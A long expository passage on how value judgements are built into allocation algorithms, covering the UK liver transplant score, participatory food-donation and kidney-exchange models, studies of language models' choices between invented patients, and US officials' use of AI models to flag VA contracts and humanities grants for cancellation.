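The Liver Advisory Group wrote the policy on behalf of NHS Blood and Transplant, which appoints the group's chair from among transplant professionals. In November 2013 a working unit was given the job of finding the scheme with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined it. Those aims were open value choices. The unit then compared four schemes by simulating 2013, when there were 1,287 registrations and 629 donors:

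| Scheme | Died or became too ill | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need (shortest survival without a transplant first) | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility (longest survival after a transplant first) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit (largest difference first) | 48 | 5,262 |

Allocating livers by benefit gave the best results, but allocating by need alone did equally well on deaths and gained 606 of the 681 extra patient-years. These results already suggested that the second forecast added little.

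The five-year window was a smaller, technical decision. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five-year follow-up data "were readily available", while longer follow-up data were not. The patients behind the models had joined the list or had their transplants between 2006 and 2012, so forecasting twenty or thirty years ahead would have involved a lot of guesswork. The choice was statistically sound, but it also helped decide which patients would get livers.

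In 2015 a patient group objected through official channels that the limit undercounted what younger patients stood to gain and did not account for the greater number of years lost when a young person dies. The Liver Advisory Group approved the scheme in principle that May. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the limit was still in place at launch and after a 2022 revision. They add that the developers discussed the limit in a 2024 paper without mentioning that it moves younger patients down the list.

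Perhaps nobody involved believed that a 65-year-old should come before an equally ill 35-year-old. A value can enter an objective without anyone knowingly holding it, when statisticians choose a default because of the data they have. That excuse is weaker after 2015, because patients had by then explained the effect and the advisory group could have given reasons for its decision to keep the limit.

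The American care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied went wrong in a similar way, because it predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Cost was a biased measure of need, whereas five-year survival is part of what the liver scheme's designers wanted to measure, but it leaves out the years after that. In both cases the problem was the quantity the designers chose to predict. Narayanan and colleagues complain that public explanations of the liver score concentrate on its inputs, so a reader could easily miss this problem.

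### When cancer seemed to lengthen life

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, described another fault in the liver score that was easier to recognise as a mistake. Predicted survival without a transplant was longer for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it, which lowered the cancer patients' scores. During the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

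The absurd result probably came from the data. The statisticians had built one waiting-list model from 660 patients with cancer and another from 3,859 without, and the two groups may have differed in ways the models did not account for. Each model could look sensible on its own, and the problem appeared only when someone put the same imaginary patient through both. The score in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* avoids this problem by using a single model for everyone.

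Giving some patients with cancer low priority may still have been right. In a reply to the letter, cited in a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues argued that younger patients with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That is a medical reason to let them wait, unlike a prediction that cancer prolongs life.

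NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 it set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that this factor was statistically significant and that officials removed its effect after discussion in two committees. Officials were therefore willing to override a statistical result when they thought it necessary. They corrected the cancer forecast but kept the five-year limit, perhaps because only the forecast was plainly an error. Whether the limit is an error depends on how much a distant year of life should count.

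### What a patient's doctors could do

The *Financial Times* investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the score existed and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She finally worked out how age affected her score using a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built.

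According to the investigation, doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal against it. A surgeon may refuse a liver offered to a named patient but may not accept it for another patient. A national panel can let an exceptional patient join the waiting list, but this does not automatically give the patient priority.

Doctors did have other livers to work with. Centres choose the recipient when a donor has died because the heart stopped, and when a liver that others have refused goes out on a "fast-track" offer to every centre. These choices are part of the policy, unlike the American practice of skipping the match run. In the scheme's first 90 months, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers through named offers based on the score, 1,699 from donors whose hearts had stopped, and 777 through fast track. (The first figure leaves out the first wave of COVID-19, when officials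 suspended named offers for more than three months and let centres choose among urgent patients.)

A doctor whose younger patient received no named offers could still find a liver, but this would not change the score for the next patient. The liver would often be riskier, because donation after the heart has stopped roughly doubles the risk that the transplanted liver will fail. Most centres also give these livers to the patient in greatest need, so a younger patient has to compete again.

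### Fewer deaths, for several possible reasons

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared registry data from before and after the scheme began. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), patients survived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplants did not worsen.

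According to the Edinburgh study, the scheme also evened out death rates across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients. If older patients used to die on the waiting list at higher rates, some of the apparent unfairness to younger patients may have corrected an earlier unfairness to older ones. But more even death rates don't show that the correction was the right size.

The score is also more consistent than local choice. Under the old system, two patients with the same illness could have different chances of a transplant because they lived in different donor zones. Now the seven liver centres share one ranking, and anyone with the formula can check it. This is partly why researchers could find the cancer and age effects. A bias in the private judgements of seven surgical teams would have been much harder to detect.

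But the 2018 change introduced the score and also replaced zones with a national list, which alone could help very sick patients in poorly served areas. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and better assessment of need explain the fall in deaths. The simulation supports them, since ranking by need produced the same number of deaths as ranking by benefit. Comparing the two rankings nationally after the launch would provide stronger evidence, but Britain has only used a national ranking by benefit.

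Later results are also less clear. Depending on the year they joined the list, 6% to 12% of patients since the launch died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the higher figures don't prove that the score has stopped working.

### The review and the choices it leaves

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in March 2025 British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. Patient charities asked for more emphasis on years gained beyond the five-year limit and for another look at the effect of age. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) also called for work on measuring quality of life, which the score omits. PSC (primary sclerosing cholangitis) is a bile duct disease, and the charity says patients with it wait longer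 than others under the scheme.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the age effect by collecting better data over a longer period, no longer using age as an input, or adding a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients roughly in line with what society thinks fair. Better data would improve a long forecast, but someone would still have to decide whether a year of life in 2050 counts as much as one in 2027. A constraint would require someone to state outright what age distribution is fair, which is harder to do in public than choosing a follow-up period.

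The scheme already has one rule of this kind. The score is a poor guide for patients with some rare conditions, so the software randomly assigns a share of donors to a separate list for them, ordered by waiting time. That share was 3% at the launch and is now 10%, in line with these patients' share of new registrations. The Liver Advisory Group has also placed patients with sudden organ failure on top of chronic liver disease above the scored list. The British Liver Trust notes that these patients are often young adults and that 70% used to die within 28 days. These exceptions help particular groups without changing how the score treats everyone else.

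The review committee presented draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support strongly agreed that the scheme needed to change and endorsed the proposals that would help its patients. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting the changes into practice. Rowe appears to be the Rowe who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about the cancer forecast. Manas also reported that patient representatives had joined every organ advisory group and that meetings would not be valid without them. He gave no date for a revised score, and the allocation policy in force since October 2025 still ranks patients by the existing one.

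## Donated food and kidney exchanges: objectives learned from people's choices

In the American kidney exercise, participants rated how much more one attribute mattered than another. Researchers can also infer weights by showing people two candidates, asking who should get the resource, and working out which weights would explain the answers. Someone who can't say how much urgency should count relative to survival may still have a view on who should get the kidney.

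A person who gives the kidney to patient A instead of patient B must put a weight above 0.545 on urgency, because the two patients tie at that weight. Suppose the same person then chooses between a patient rated 0.8 for urgency and 0.2 for survival and another rated 0.5 for urgency and 0.8 for survival, and picks the second. Those two tie at a weight of about 0.667, so the person's weight must be below that. After two choices, the weight must be between 0.545 and 0.667, and more choices would narrow the range further.

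People's answers are rarely this consistent, so researchers use random utility models, which assume that people usually choose the option they value more but make mistakes more often when two options are close in value. In the simplest version, each option's typical value to a person is a weighted sum of facts about it, and software looks for the weights that best fit that person's answers.

### What "fair" meant in Pittsburgh

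412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away, and volunteers deliver it to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reported interviews about how an algorithm should choose who gets each donation. Lizarondo worked for the non-profit. The manager who made these choices at the time admitted that she might favour places that answered the phone or had staff she liked.

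The researchers showed people three rules. One sent food to the nearest recipient, one gave every recipient an equal chance, and one gave better odds to those in greater need. Three of the five volunteers preferred equal chances, and some doubted that anyone could rank need. None of the donors wanted equal chances. A Black volunteer objected that the nearest-recipient rule would exclude Black neighbourhoods, which were far from the donors.

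All the pantry clients thought greater need should count for more. Most of the five people interviewed from recipient organisations agreed at first, but three refused to rank the factors that might measure need. One did not know whether ten years of hunger mattered more than ten weeks. A pantry client suggested letting people vote on the factors.

### A model for each person

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) presents a system built around voting. At the time, 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a similar imbalance in a later service that finds food banks for rejected truckloads of food.

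The team recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three staff of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one were white. No clients took part, although a client had originally suggested voting. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally didn't know how the food reached them and that the non-profit had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for clients instead.

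The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area a recipient serves, and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients, and the software fitted a model to the answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They later saw both models as unlabelled graphs and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

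The two methods sometimes produced different values from the same person. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her answers to the pairs put more weight on travel time, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the fitted model because she thought it was more practical. A manager at a recipient organisation chose his written rules, even though they predicted 76% of his answers to new pairs and the fitted model predicted 90%. According to *WeBuildAI*, he thought policy should start from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

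### From 23 rankings to one

For each donation, the software uses every participant's model to rank all the eligible recipients. It combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Here is an invented case with three voters:

| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
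| Staff member | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
| Recipient organisation | School club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | School club |

The shelter gets 4 points, the pantry 3 and the club 2. The shelter wins because nobody put it last, even though only one voter put it first.

In Pittsburgh, some groups' votes counted more than others'. All but one of the participants the team asked thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the non-profit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Applying the first three shares to the voters in the table gives the pantry 111 points (2 × 46 + 19), the shelter 108 and the club 48, so the pantry wins. Each of the three actual staff members had about 15% of the votes, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3%.

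A Borda result can also depend on who else is on the list. Suppose three voters have equal votes. Two rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the club third, and the other ranks the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third. The pantry and the shelter tie on 4 points. If the club is closed and drops off the list, the pantry beats the shelter by 2 to 1.

### Results on past donations

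The team ran the system on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
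| Median distance, miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, over slightly shorter distances. But choosing recipients at random also spread the food evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so that result didn't require anyone's values. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' judgements made a difference, since random choice did not produce it.

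The study didn't compare the algorithm with a simple formula written by the staff alone. Software that considers all 380 eligible recipients might do better than a busy dispatcher working from memory, whoever chose the weights. The simulation also applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, so the real improvement could be smaller.

Dispatchers would keep the final choice. The software shows them the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each one's Borda score and average rank in each group. Almost all the participants liked this arrangement, and a staff member pointed out that a computer wouldn't know which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies. But dispatchers could also return to old habits by repeatedly picking familiar recipients from the twelve. The simulation did not include a dispatcher, and when the paper appeared in November 2019 the team had not yet put the system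 into use.

### Breaking ties between kidney swaps

Some patients have a relative who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Longer rings are possible, but surgeons must do all the operations in a ring at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Software searches for the best set of swaps.

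Several sets of exchanges often help the same number of patients. For example, one patient may have blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, and standard software chooses between those two arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used lay people's judgements to make this choice.

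The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient attributes should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, choosing one from each of the 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

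The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p such that

chance of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so people would choose the healthy patient about 81% of the time (1/(1 + 0.236)). A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

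These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much the difference matters. If everyone preferred one patient only slightly, the gap in scores would still be huge. Freedman and colleagues therefore refused to use the scores to decide whether one favoured patient was worth two others. Their software first finds the largest number of patients that swaps can help. Then, among the sets of swaps that help that many patients, it picks the one with the highest total score.

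In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7% of pairs found a match whether or not the priorities were used, since they served only to break ties. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the priorities, but using them meant that the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB.

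The exact scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results were almost the same. An exchange that used weights only to break ties could therefore ask people for a ranking and avoid much of the argument over exact scores, though it would still have to defend the ranking. Freedman and colleagues advise against using theirs in a real exchange, partly because the participants had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

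### Different answers on different days

Fitting a model to someone's choices assumes that the person has settled preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. Each session included 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

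On the pairs that divided opinion, participants departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on average. In the second study, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would give two different answers about a quarter of the time if asked the same question twice (1 − 0.86² − 0.14² = 0.24). Accidental selections probably explain little of this, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. Participants were less consistent on pairs they found difficult.

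A random utility model allows for some inconsistency, and asking more questions can average out passing moods. It is harder to account for people changing the rule they use. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some participants changed their rule. People are least consistent on the controversial pairs, where the choice of weights has the most effect, since almost any reasonable weights would get the easy pairs right.

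Unstable answers may not be mistakes. If two patients are on a par in Ruth Chang's sense, a person could reasonably choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The instability could then help a designer find the hard choices that a person or a published rule should settle.

The Pittsburgh project dealt with instability in people's choices partly by giving them time. One participant noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size shouldn't matter, and then checked this view on new pairs. For another volunteer, the fitted model predicted only 56% of new answers, little better than a coin toss, while the volunteer's written rules predicted 80%.

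Designers can also use active learning, in which software chooses each question based on earlier answers so that it can ask fewer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well this works depends on what designers assume about people's preferences and how much people's answers vary.

### What the designers still decide

Participants can only express views about the facts they are shown. Freedman and colleagues kept the three most popular categories from their first survey. They dropped the fourth, whether a patient has dependants, although 18 people had said it should count. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions, but the researchers had used it as an example in the question.

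The Pittsburgh team left out each recipient's address and type of organisation because these details might have led participants to rely on stereotypes about the recipient's clients. This was reasonable, but it also meant that participants, one of whom worked at an animal shelter, could not directly prioritise food pantries over animal shelters.

The form of the model also limits which preferences it can represent. A weighted sum can favour large organisations or small ones, but it can't favour medium-sized ones over both, as some of the non-profit's staff did. Some participants rejected their fitted models because they disagreed with the rules the models had learned. They could do this only because the team had shown them the models, a step most surveys omit.

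### Caring about the whole allocation

A person may also care about how everyone else fares. In 2024 Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, proposed asking people for their views on the objective as well as on the goods they want. Their main example is a person who dislikes inequality. When two people share the goods, each person's value for an allocation is

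own benefit − α × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other)

where α and β measure how much the person minds being behind or ahead.

Suppose one way of sharing donated food gives two families benefits of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. A designer who adds up benefits prefers the first, by 12 to 10. If both families have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, the first allocation is worth 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 9.2 to the better-off family and 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4 to the other, or 8.8 in total. The equal allocation is still worth 10. Switching to it therefore lowers the designer's original total by 2 but raises the total value to the families, as they measure it, by 1.2.

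Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss on the original measure grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, regardless of how many people take part. A single person can lose much more, as the first family does when its benefit falls from 10 to 5, and the worst individual loss can grow with the number of people. The results are mathematical and involve no real participants. The designer still lists the possible objectives and decides to add everyone's values with equal weight.

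Participants in Pittsburgh could give some weight to how food was distributed overall, because the factors included how often and how recently each recipient had received food. But they judged one donation at a time, whereas the American kidney committee could look at a whole simulated year before choosing its weights.

### A queue for humanitarian aid

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a proposal dated November 2026, would apply the method to humanitarian aid, after rich countries' official aid fell by 23.1% in 2025. Participants would work through 27 dilemmas about who should get scarce help, in six languages. The model would learn eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria and blend them according to each participant's circumstances. Fitting a single set of weights to people from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds, and the blending is meant to avoid this.

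A person sets the weights, which are readable, and may veto the results. The software ranks households and builds a queue within the budget, but it is not allowed to reject anyone. This rule protects households less than it seems to. If there is money for 500 households and 2,000 are waiting, the household ranked 1,900th gets nothing, even though neither the software nor a person rejected it. A reviewer who starts at the top of the queue may never see its case.

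Nowak has tested the model only on synthetic data. The simulated population gave 104 million responses based on preferences that Nowak had fixed in advance. The model passed all sixteen planned checks of whether it could recover those preferences and work as intended, though Nowak concedes that two of the checks were weaker than their titles suggest. This is a sensible way to test the software, because nobody knows the right answer for real people's values, but it can't show that real people have the kind of preferences the model assumes. Only 12 people had tried the survey, and Nowak set their answers aside as internal testing.

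The names of the seven criteria are secret until August 2030 so that future participants don't know what the dilemmas measure. This secrecy makes sense for an experiment, but an aid agency that used the model before then couldn't tell families the criteria without breaking the embargo.

### Who answers for the result

The Mechanical Turk workers only supplied data. They earned about a dollar each for a few minutes of answering questions and had no say in how the researchers used their answers. The Pittsburgh participants had far more control, since they chose between versions of their own models, saw other groups' views and decided how to divide the votes. Their judgements determined most of the objective, which makes them value-holders.

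None of them was accountable for the result. If 412 Food Rescue adopted it, the organization would be accountable and would have to explain 23 models and a voting rule, which is harder than defending one published set of weights.

All the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the non-profit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. A donor trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the researchers, a reason that would not apply to a pantry client who had never met them. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that an institution may use public input as a "permission structure" for bad outcomes. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that repeated consultation may also wear people out if nothing changes.

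The Pittsburgh team hoped to include clients later and was considering an open system that would let people join and update their models at any time. Participants could then correct an objective they had come to regret, but no one would have to explain the objective to a recipient who lost out. A standing committee of participants could provide that explanation if it published its reasons and heard complaints, and if the non-profit gave it the power to change the weights.

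## Language models asked to supply the judgement themselves

The participants in Pittsburgh answered dozens of questions before software could rank food pantries on their behalf, but an official can ask a language model for a judgement without such preparation. The official can paste in a description of two patients and ask which should get the kidney, or paste in the first pages of a contract and ask whether it can be cancelled. If the official doesn't specify how much each factor should count, the answer depends on preferences the model acquired in training. Researchers have measured some of those preferences with invented patients, and in 2025 American officials used models in this way on real contracts and grants.

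### Invented patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a set of kidney allocation dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to people. The study first appeared in 2025, and its models date from that year or earlier: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

The first test described each patient by age, drinks per day and number of dependants, and nine of the 14 pairs differed on only one of these. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They disagreed about dependants, with Claude 3.5 Haiku preferring patients who had fewer, while GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred those who had more, as people did. These three models departed from people's choices when age or drinking also differed.

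The second test used Freedman and colleagues' eight invented patients, who differed in age, drinking and history of cancer. Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. Among the four in between, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many models did the opposite. Some models decided every case on a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

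A weighted sum does the same thing when one weight is larger than all the others together. If a patient gets 0.6 for being young, 0.25 for drinking little and 0.15 for being healthy, youth wins every time, because the other two add up to only 0.4. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, youth beats either of the others alone but loses to both together. People's answers looked more like the second set, since people might pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer.

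Dickerson and colleagues also used the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' work on unstable preferences. Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. On several of the controversial pairs, most models chose the patient most people had not chosen. They gave more weight to expected years of life and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. A hospital that checked a model only on easy cases would have missed these differences.

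The models rarely expressed indecision. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models did, but far less than people did. Wording the option differently, for example as "I need more information", made little difference. Ruth Chang's proposal that a machine should detect hard choices and pass them to a person would not work well with models like these, because they would refer very few choices.

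The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 choices from 132 people. This raised the share of those people's other choices that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%. The models also learned to choose the coin toss, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a toss. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 78% of the choices between patients from the same data. A hospital that had already collected people's choices would therefore gain no accuracy on this task by using a language model, and it could inspect the tree more easily.

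### When only blame separates the patients

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) retested Llama 3.3 and tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. They ran seven of the twelve both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the main scenario, patients A and B were identical except that B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs and had stopped after the diagnosis. B's doctor expected B to do as well as A after the transplant.

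| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Most common choice | Patient A (67.6%) | Decide at random (82.6%) |
| "Unfair to decide on B's habit" (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| "B's own fault" if A gets the kidney (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5, from a related scenario) | 4.42 | 4.43 |

The models rated B about as blameworthy for the habit as people did, but most of them did not factor this into who should get the kidney. Giving the patients equal chances is a defensible position here, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the people were right. They worry that a doctor who sees the model rate B as responsible might assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

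Whether B could have known the risk also affected the models' ratings much more than people's. The models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7 when neither B nor most of B's community had known that the habit was dangerous. People's average rating varied by only about 0.4 across the same conditions. An agency that relied on such a model would be more lenient towards people from poorly informed communities. That might be a good policy, but nobody at the agency would have chosen it.

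The models in the first study hardly ever flipped the coin, while those in the second usually chose at random. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the scenarios. Patients in the first study differed in age, health or dependants, which many people consider relevant, whereas those in the second differed only in blame. The wording of the random option doesn't seem to explain the difference, because five of the models in the second study chose it 79% of the time as "decide randomly" and 74% as "flip a coin". But the models in the first study mostly favoured the lighter drinker even when drinking was the only difference, perhaps because the scenarios didn't state that both patients would do equally well. Only Llama 3.3 was in both studies, so some of the change may also come from differences between the models.

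Both studies used stylised cases, and most of the people in them came from Western countries. Their results also varied between models. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time, while GPT-5.4 mini gave it to B in about a fifth of trials. A hospital that switched model suppliers could therefore change who gets kidneys without changing its instructions.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

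In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, had the job of sorting them. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. He started on 17 March and had a first version of his sorting program the next day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and published its findings that June.

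Lavingia instructed an OpenAI model to label a contract "munchable" if it did not directly support patient care. Other instructions covered work that VA staff could easily take over, "soft services", and anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

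The prompt didn't define its most important terms. According to ProPublica's line-by-line analysis, it had no definitions of core medical services, necessary consultants or DEI, and the model had nothing to compare prices with when assessing whether they were reasonable. The prompt described direct patient care in more detail, but the model still had to judge which equipment was "critical". Nearly every justification the model gave mentioned direct patient care, and a third included the claim that the VA could do the work in-house.

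The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, because it failed to extract any information about the contract and treated the work as administrative.

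Lavingia and his colleagues also revised the prompt after seeing results. He recalled that someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the clarifications prompted by past errors dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. In effect, the team was lowering the threshold for flagging a contract, although it did not express that threshold as a number.

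Lavingia put the flagged contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He said nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and that staff corrected the wrong dollar values. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

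The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's lists. At least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on Lavingia's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. Even if all 655 were on that list, officials had cancelled at most a third of the flagged contracts by then. This is some evidence that reviewers did not approve the whole list, though more cancellations may have been on the way. It doesn't show how much the label influenced the decisions they made.

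Kasperowicz called the review a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia accepted that the program made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to ProPublica.

### One question about humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The fullest account of how the government chose which grants to cancel is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), in which a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful.

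NEH staff first rated each grant for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over, though neither had worked in government or run a grant programme before. Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and testified that he was looking for more to terminate. He pasted in each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

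ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT flagged a grant for a museum's heating and air conditioning.

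Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the resulting list with its explanations, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose explanation showed no DEI component, while acknowledging that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. When lawyers later showed him examples from the list, he agreed that several explanations made no sense.

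On paper, McDonald was a reviewer with full authority, but in practice he lacked two of the EDPS's conditions for meaningful review because he didn't have the relevant information and wasn't free to override.

ChatGPT's answers may not have changed the outcome much. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and another NEH official said that DOGE also wanted to cut grants merely because they didn't fit the new administration's priorities. If officials intended to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons. The judge similarly thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted grounds for termination, but nobody tested this.

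The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage that SDNY Blog quotes. She ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) notes that she ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

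### Objectives written in words

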